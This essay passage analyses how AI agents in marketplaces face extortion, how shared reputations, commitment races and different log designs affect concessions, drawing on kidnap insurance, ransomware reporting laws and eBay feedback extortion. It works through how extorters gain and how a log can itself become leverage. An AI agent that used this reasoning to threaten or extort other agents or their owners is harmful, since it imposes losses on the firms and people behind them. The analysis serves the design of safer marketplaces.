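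Whether a shared reputation makes agents tougher depends on who decides how they respond. For example, 1,000 firms might use copies of one model, and a concession by any of them might attract ten more threats, spread evenly across the group. If all the targets yield, those threats cost the group 20. If each firm decides for itself, a threatened firm saves 1 by conceding and expects to bear only 0.02 of the group's loss, so it yields, as would any other firm in its place.

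A developer that set one policy for all the copies and cared about its customers' losses would count the full 20, so it would refuse even if resisting caused ten times the loss of yielding. A trivial demand on one customer could then lead to a very damaging standoff, much as the United States found itself committed to Quemoy. The developer would also have many future extorters to deter, so refusing could be worthwhile even at low visibility.

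Copies of a model may behave almost identically, unlike the members of Tirole's groups, so one copy's behavior can be much stronger evidence of how another will act. But Oesterheld and colleagues found in experiments that rewording a model's instructions can change how often it gives in. Someone reading the log who knows only which model an agent uses could easily overestimate how well one copy's concession predicts what the next copy will do.

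### Reading the policy instead of the record

An extorter that could inspect a target's policy would have less use for a record of the target's past standoffs. This could prevent a lot of harm, because a target that could prove in advance that it would refuse might not need to go through standoffs to establish a reputation.

Inspection would also reveal which targets give in. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarizes earlier work on agents that can pay to simulate each other. Simulation helps them cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can leave them worse off by making new threats possible. An extorter could run a private copy of the target to look for the demand most likely to succeed, which a log of past standoffs would show less precisely.

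Inspection also has limits. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that agents may not be able to read all of each other's code and that an owner can change the code afterwards. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* adds that advanced AI systems could remain as hard for one another to interpret as human brains are for humans. As long as AI systems are that hard to interpret, readers will probably still want to know what an agent has done.

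The essay also argues that promises to cooperate may be easier to verify than threats. Verification often takes work from both sides, and a target has no reason to help an extorter prove that a threat is serious. A kidnapper, for example, could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract that binds him to kill his hostages. But a target that has committed itself to refusing gains if extorters check that commitment. This asymmetry would favour deterrence, though the essay makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which suit destructive threats. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that transparency may make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive.

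If extorters and targets can both bind themselves irrevocably, the outcome depends largely on who does so first. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) analyses commitments that an agent cannot undo and that can depend on what others have committed to. In its nuclear example, Britain could extract favours from other countries if it committed before they did.

### Why verified commitments can still collide

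In practice, neither side may know which agent committed first. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026, Center on Long-Term Risk) describes two agents disputing a resource. Before they bargain, each can bind itself to rules about what it will demand, find out what the other has committed to, or deliberately avoid finding out. Eventually each learns the other's rules. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. Otherwise, each does what it had planned for a breakdown, which may be to fight.

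All commitments in this model are fully credible, so a fight can't result from one agent thinking the other is bluffing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda gives an example in which two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of something. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in that demand before either learns that the other has too.

An agent that waits to see its rival's demand can avoid a dispute, but it may get a smaller share. Suppose two purchasing agents want the same 100 batteries and each can demand 60 or 40. If both demand 60, the dispute leaves each with the equivalent of 10 batteries. If one agent is known to wait, its rival can safely commit to 60, which leaves the waiting agent with 40. An agent that commits to 60 without waiting gets 60 if its rival asks for 40 and 10 otherwise. On average, committing is better than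 waiting if the agent thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to ask for 40. If both agents put that chance at 70 percent, both commit to 60 and each ends up with 10.

More elaborate rules do not necessarily solve this. An agent could promise to lower its demand whenever it conflicts with a rival's, but the rival would then have a reason to demand more from any agent that made this promise. DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents predict each other correctly, so each can have good reasons for its choice and still end up in a fight.

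Verified commitments would therefore remove one source of pressure, because a target that can prove it will refuse the next threat does not have to show this by resisting the current one. But some of that pressure moves to an earlier stage, where agents gain by committing quickly, demanding more and refusing to look at what others have done.

A log would still matter at that stage. DiGiovanni's model covers only two agents at a time and leaves out reputation, but the battery example shows how reputation could affect the outcome. If a log shows that one agent has always locked in 60, its rival will think the first agent less likely to settle for 40, and will ask for 40 itself. The aggressive agent then gains 20 batteries because of its record. The record also prevents a collision if only one agent has such a history. If both do, and neither reads the other's record, they collide as before.

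The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda proposes safe Pareto improvements to make such collisions less harmful. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side better off, whatever its original strategy. Surrogate goals are one kind. In another, agents whose demands conflict simulate the fight and accept the simulated result instead of fighting.

This reduces the damage without changing who has to back down, so agents would still benefit from a reputation for toughness. It could also encourage them to demand more. If a collision left each purchasing agent with the equivalent of 10 batteries, locking in a demand for 60 would be worthwhile only if the chance that the rival would ask for 40 was above 60 percent. If a collision left each with the equivalent of 30, that chance would only need to be above one third. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to accept these arrangements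 only if accepting them doesn't lead the other side to raise its demands.

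## Should concessions be logged, or only threats?

When Alice threatens Bob's firm, a marketplace can record that she made the threat and how Bob's agent answered it. The first fact is useful mainly to agents that might deal with Alice, and the second to agents that might threaten Bob. The marketplace's operator can publish either, both or neither, which gives four designs.

| Design | Whom it exposes | What an extorter learns about targets | What others learn about extorters |
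|---|---|---|---|
| No log | Nobody | Nothing beyond the market average | Nothing |
| Threats only | Extorters | Nothing | Who makes threats, but not who carries them out |
| Outcomes only | Targets | Who yields and who resists | Nothing about any particular extorter |
| Everything | Both | Who yields and who resists | Who makes threats, and who backs down |

A threats-only log can still reveal concessions. If it names the target and shows any harm that followed, readers who see a threat but no harm will guess that the target gave in, so the log has to leave out either the target's name or the aftermath. It also can't let targets add their refusals voluntarily, because those that refused would gladly do so and readers would take everyone else's silence as a concession.

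### The four designs in numbers

In the earlier case, each target meets two extorters in turn and one target in five is committed. If some customers also stop dealing with an agent once a threat by that agent is logged, and the lost business is worth *r*, a threat brings the extorter (1 − *q*)*b* − *qk* − *r* on average, where *q* is the chance of resistance. With the same numbers as before, this is positive only when *q* is below (1 − *r*)/2. If *r* is 0.3, the threshold falls from 50 to 35 percent.

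| Lost business of 0.3 per logged threat | Threats made | Threats conceded to | Threats carried out | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No log | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 3.20 |
| Threats only | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 3.20 |
| Outcomes only | 1.80 | 1.30 | 0.50 | 3.30 |
| Everything | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.60 |

Logging only threats changes nothing here, because an extorter that expects to gain 0.6 from a threat will accept losing 0.3 in business. If the lost business were worth more than 0.6, all threats would stop without any target having to fight.

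The full log does much better than either half alone. An extorter that reads about a refusal now stays away if it thinks the chance that the target is committed is above 35 percent, rather than 50 percent. More ordinary targets can therefore copy committed ones before a refusal stops deterring extorters. In equilibrium, 57 percent of all targets would refuse a first threat, so the first extorter never makes one. The second extorter still makes a threat, because it has no record to read and its target has no later extorter to deter. The same result holds for any loss of business between about 0.11 and 0.6.

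These totals leave out the lost business itself, which would add 0.6 to the threats-only row and 0.3 to the last one. They also assume that extorters always carry out their threats. Real extorters could back down, but a full log would show who had, which would discourage them from doing so. Some extorters, such as criminal gangs, have no honest business to lose, so *r* is zero and the full log does no better in this model than a log of outcomes.

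### Letting a target give way in private

The case for hiding concessions comes from the study of diplomacy. In the standard account, a leader who wants others to believe a threat should make it publicly, because voters would punish the leader for backing down. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, adds that the leader who receives the threat has voters too. A private threat is less credible, but it lets that leader give way without being punished at home. In his model, it can be as effective as a fully credible public threat. His historical example is the Alaska-Canada border dispute.

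In the running example, a target that expects a public concession to attract one more extorter refuses to yield even when it is certain the extorter will carry out the threat, and total harm is 4. Yielding in private loses the target only 2, so it gives way whenever it thinks the chance of harm is above two thirds, and total harm is 1. A private threat that the target thinks is 70 percent likely to be carried out can therefore settle a standoff that would become a fight if the threat were public, even if the target were certain of it.

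Kurizaki's argument also applies to a log, because publicity makes conceding more harmful in both cases. Kurizaki's audiences are voters, who punish a leader for yielding, while a log's readers include extorters, who take advantage of agents that yield. An AI agent might face both punishment and extortion, since its owner could replace it for conceding where customers could see.

### What private settlements leave behind

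Private standoffs end peacefully because the extorter gets what it wants. In the earlier market without a log, 90 of 100 targets yielded and extorters made a net gain of 80. Each concession made sense for the target that made it, but it gave the extorter a reason to threaten the next target.

Whether secrecy reduces harm depends on how many later threats it allows. A private concession causes a total harm of 1 and a public fight causes 4. If fighting would end the extortion, it causes less harm than conceding when it prevents more than three later concessions. If fighting would deter nobody, the private concession is better.

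Hiding concessions also deprives later targets of a warning that could reduce their losses. Suppose a target loses 2 by yielding and 3 by resisting. If it knows that an extorter is active, it can take a precaution that loses it 0.2 but halves the loss from resisting to 1.5. It then loses 1.7 in total by preparing and refusing, which is less than the 2 it would lose by yielding.

But a useful warning can describe the extorter and its methods without naming the last target or revealing that the target paid. This part of the objection therefore supports logging threats, which a marketplace can do while keeping concessions private. Only the argument about profit supports making concessions public, and it works only if publicity makes targets resist more, instead of directing extorters to those that yield.

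### A record that kidnappers cannot read

Insurers that cover kidnapping have built a detailed log of concessions and kept it from the extorters. *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2016), by the political economist Anja Shortland, describes this system at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market where all such policies end up. About 20 insurers compete there for customers, but they follow the same procedure after a kidnapping and tell one another the settlement in each case. They can shut out any insurer that withholds this information or shares it outside the market.

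*The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (2017), a Conversable Economist blog post that quotes Shortland's research at length, describes a kidnapping in Mexico. The kidnappers demanded $1 million for a company owner and threatened to mutilate him. The insurer's consultant knew that earlier cases in the area had settled for around $100,000. On his advice, the victim's brother offered $40,000, then raised the offer in smaller and smaller steps. After 16 days the kidnappers accepted $99,814. The record of past concessions helped the target because only the target's side could read it.

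Insurers try hard to keep ransom insurance secret. The terms in *What to do in a Crisis*, from the ship insurer London P&I Club, withdraw cover for all later events if a customer reveals without permission that the policy exists, except in confidence to people who need to know. Shortland (2019), in *Held to ransom*, explains that employers don't tell their staff about the policy, so that a hostage has no reason to mention it. It is less clear how strictly insurers enforce such rules. Harrington, in *In confidence, but how strict?*, points out that an insurer would face a huge backlash if it left a hostage in captivity because somebody had revealed the policy.

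The insurers aim for a ransom that gets the hostage home but leaves the kidnappers with no profit. In the extortion game, this means lowering *b*, the extorter's gain, which can deter threats without targets becoming any tougher. If negotiators reduce *b* from 1 to 0.2, a threat stops being worthwhile once one target in six resists, instead of one in two.

*Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (Good Authority, 2016), also by Shortland, reports that about 98 percent of insured victims of criminal kidnappings return safely. For many years, pirates in the Niger Delta released hostages within a week for about $10,000 each. In Somalia, by contrast, a few very large ransoms set off a boom in piracy that only a military intervention could stop.

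This is encouraging, but it does not isolate the effect of secrecy. The same insurers put customers in touch with security advisers, who help them get protection from local power holders against kidnapping, sometimes by paying for it. Some kidnappings are therefore prevented by concessions made earlier and more quietly.

Insurers have not managed the same thing with ransomware, software that locks or steals a victim's data for ransom. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance*, which draws on a workshop with 25 specialists in kidnapping and ransomware, reports that kidnap insurers had agreed on how to negotiate and held one another to it. Cyber insurers, in a fast-growing and very competitive market, had no agreed practice and no institution to enforce one.

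A marketplace with a single operator that can expel members looks more like Lloyd's than an open registry does. But a purchasing agent, unlike a kidnap insurer, could be a target today and an extorter tomorrow, so a log open to all targets would soon be open to extorters. The operator, or an insurer, would have to read the log for the targets and advise them without showing them the entries.

### Reporting ransoms to the government

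Since 30 May 2025, Australia has required businesses with a turnover of at least A$3 million and operators of critical infrastructure to report any ransom they pay after a cyberattack to the government within 72 hours. In *Mandatory ransomware and cyber extortion payment reporting*, the Australian Department of Home Affairs asks for the amount demanded, the amount paid, the type of malware and a short account of any negotiation. Officials may use the reports only for certain purposes, such as responding to the attack or intelligence work.

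iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups* (2026) found that in the first eight months organisations reported 94 payments, 19 of them by operators of critical infrastructure. The total is public but the individual amounts are not, so an attacker learns that Australian firms often pay without learning which ones.

Later targets can still get a warning, because the payment reports go to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. Martin (2026), in *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets*, reports that the agency sent more than 4,400 notifications of possible attacks in the year to June. It shares nothing a victim tells it without the victim's consent, according to the same article. More than half of the individual warnings drew on declassified intelligence, so the total doesn't show how much the payment reports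 contribute. The Strategist's *Mandatory ransomware reporting* (2025) argued for telling the public more about what officials learn from the reports, because silence often helps only the attackers.

In TechSpot's *Australia becomes first country to force disclosure of ransomware payments*, an incident-response director at the security firm Semperis warns that compulsory reporting could shame victims without reducing the number of attacks. Confidential reports should cause little shame, but his concern about the number of attacks is harder to answer. Semperis found that over 70 percent of 1,000 companies hit by ransomware had paid. If 30 percent of targets resist, a threat in the running example still earns 0.4 on average, and a private report doesn't change that.

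Shortland writes that firms and families who settle generously are often targeted again, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that firms that pay may suffer another attack, but neither gives a rate. Even a high rate of repeat attacks would not prove that paying caused them, because a firm with weak security is more likely both to pay and to be attacked again. The data on states that backed down have the same problem.

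A fair test would compare firms that paid with similar firms that refused. Australia's log of concessions cannot provide this comparison, because the Department of Home Affairs doesn't require a report from a firm that receives a demand and doesn't pay.

Britain announced a plan on 3 December 2026 that would log both threats and concessions. Medium and large organisations would have to report every ransomware attack within 72 hours of discovering it, file a second report after 28 days, and disclose any payment after making it (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). Officials could then check whether firms that paid are later attacked more often than firms that refused.

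The plan would also ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) predicts that criminals will lose interest in victims that can't pay. The law would make these organisations committed types in the extortion game, but that protects them only if attackers know the ban covers them. Attackers can easily recognise a hospital or a council, but the government will not publish a list of the infrastructure companies, so for those companies the ban only raises the average chance of refusal. If a failed attack loses the attacker 0.1, that chance would have to exceed 91 percent to make attacks unprofitable.

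### Judging an act by what came before it

A log could also publish a judgement about each agent instead of the bare facts. Suppose Bob's agent refuses a demand from Alice's agent, which then starts the bidding war it threatened. If the log records only that the two agents were in a ruinous bidding war, a cautious customer might avoid both. A judgement that took context into account would count the episode against Alice's agent for making the threat, but not against Bob's for refusing the demand.

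This affects whether refusing is worthwhile. In the running example, deterring one later extorter more than makes up for the loss from a refusal. But if a bare record also drove away customers worth more than 1 to the target, the target would lose more by refusing than it saved. Treating resistance as justified removes this extra loss while keeping the penalty for extorters.

*Culture Clash* (Fouka and Schläpfer, 2022) includes a simple rule of this kind in a model of cooperation between strangers. Players meet in pairs, and each can contribute to a joint project, defect by contributing nothing, or avoid the project. Contributing earns a player a good reputation and defecting earns a bad one, but if either player avoids the project, both keep the reputations they had. Players can therefore shun a known defector without looking like defectors themselves.

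A marketplace could treat refusing an extorter the same way. If the log then showed only whether each agent was in good standing, targets that had resisted would look identical to targets that had yielded. Such a log would expose the same agents as a threats-only log, but it would also require someone to judge whether each threat was justified.

The hard part is judging whether an act was a threat. Alice may describe her threat as a fair response to a payment that Bob's agent missed. A supplier that holds back batteries may have found a fault in them or may be pressing a demand. If the log covers only the step before a threat, a patient extorter can provoke its target into committing the first recorded offence and then present its own threat as retaliation. Covering more steps requires more evidence and gives both sides more to argue about.

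### When two groups read the same entry differently

Even accurate judgements help only if readers agree on what counts as good conduct. Fouka and Schläpfer mainly study what happens when readers disagree. Their players can also punish a partner after the project by giving up some of their own payoff. One kind of group remembers who contributed, while the other remembers who punished defectors, as in a culture of honour. Either kind of memory can keep a group cooperating.

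Suppose a player gives up 0.9 to contribute, and both the player and its partner receive 0.75 in return. Contributing leaves the player 0.15 worse off, so it needs another reason to contribute. In the first kind of group, players contribute to earn a good reputation, which persuades later partners to cooperate. In the second, they contribute because they fear punishment. A player that expects to lose 0.5 as punishment will contribute, but it will defect against a partner known never to punish.

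The arrangement fails when the two kinds of group meet. Members of the first group don't punish, because their own group gives them no credit for it. Members of the second group therefore always defect against them, and the first group avoids the second if it can. Fouka and Schläpfer find that cooperation between such groups is half what it would be if both relied on punishment.

Sharing records across the two groups doesn't solve the problem. A member of the punishing group can now see that its partner has always cooperated, but this gives it no reason to cooperate in return, because it is looking for a history of punishment and its partner has none.

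Something similar could happen if developers trained their agents to interpret a log of standoffs differently. One developer's agents might treat a carried-out threat as proof of reliability, while another's might treat it as a reason to stay away. The first group would then see the second's record of peaceful settlements as an invitation to make demands. This is only an analogy, since the model doesn't include extortion, but it suggests that a marketplace should define what its log entries mean as well as collect them.

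Fouka and Schläpfer also looked for the effect in real societies, using the share of traditional stories about revenge as a sign of how much a society values punishment. Governments and ethnic groups that differed more on this measure were more likely to fight each other. A one standard deviation larger difference went with a quarter of a standard deviation higher probability of conflict. The pattern remained after they controlled for differences in language and religion. Folklore is an indirect measure of how people judge one another today, so the result is suggestive at best.

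### When the record becomes the threat

If a bad log entry can hurt an agent, others can threaten to write one. This happened on the auction site eBay, where buyers and sellers rated each other. *Privacy-Enhanced Reputation-Feedback Methods to Reduce Feedback Extortion in Online Auctions* (Goodrich and Kerschbaum, 2011) describes sellers who threatened to give unhappy buyers a bad rating if the buyers rated them honestly.

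In their example, a good rating is worth 5 to the person who receives it, a bad one −5, and giving an honest rating is worth 3 to the giver. Suppose a buyer thinks the seller deserves a bad rating. If she gives him one and he still rates her well, she gets 8. If he retaliates, she gets −2. If she rates him well instead and he does the same, she gets 5. She therefore does better to rate him well if she thinks the chance of retaliation is above 30 percent.

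On eBay, only 0.3 percent of transactions received a negative rating, but when one side left one, the other side did too more than 37 percent of the time. Some of those second ratings were probably honest, because a deal can disappoint both sides. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings, so they could no longer threaten buyers with them. But the change also made ratings of buyers nearly useless and left buyers free to threaten sellers.

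Goodrich and Kerschbaum analyse a less drastic solution, in which the site keeps each rating sealed until both sides have submitted theirs, so the seller can't base his rating on the buyer's. Whatever he does, she gains 3 by being honest. This result comes from game theory rather than from a trial on a real site. A seller who expects a bad rating can still keep it from appearing by withholding his own. Publishing whatever ratings the site has received by a fixed date would prevent this.

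The parties to a standoff could file sealed accounts in the same way, which would stop an extorter from saying "report me and I'll report you". But sealing the accounts would not stop an extorter from threatening to publish a target's concession, which is more dangerous. Suppose a target has privately given in to a demand for 2, and ten more extorters are still to come. If the concession became public, the target could lose another 20, so the first extorter can come back and demand far more than 2 to keep it out of the log. Writing the entry takes almost no effort, so the threat is worth making unless the target is nearly certain to refuse.

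A log that lets the parties choose whether to report a concession therefore creates a new way to extort. The operator can prevent this by recording every concession automatically, which exposes every target that yields, or by accepting no reports of concessions. If it accepts none, an agent could still demand payment for not reporting a threat that its victim never made. The operator could prevent most of that by logging only threats sent through the marketplace's messaging system, where it can read what the accused agent wrote.
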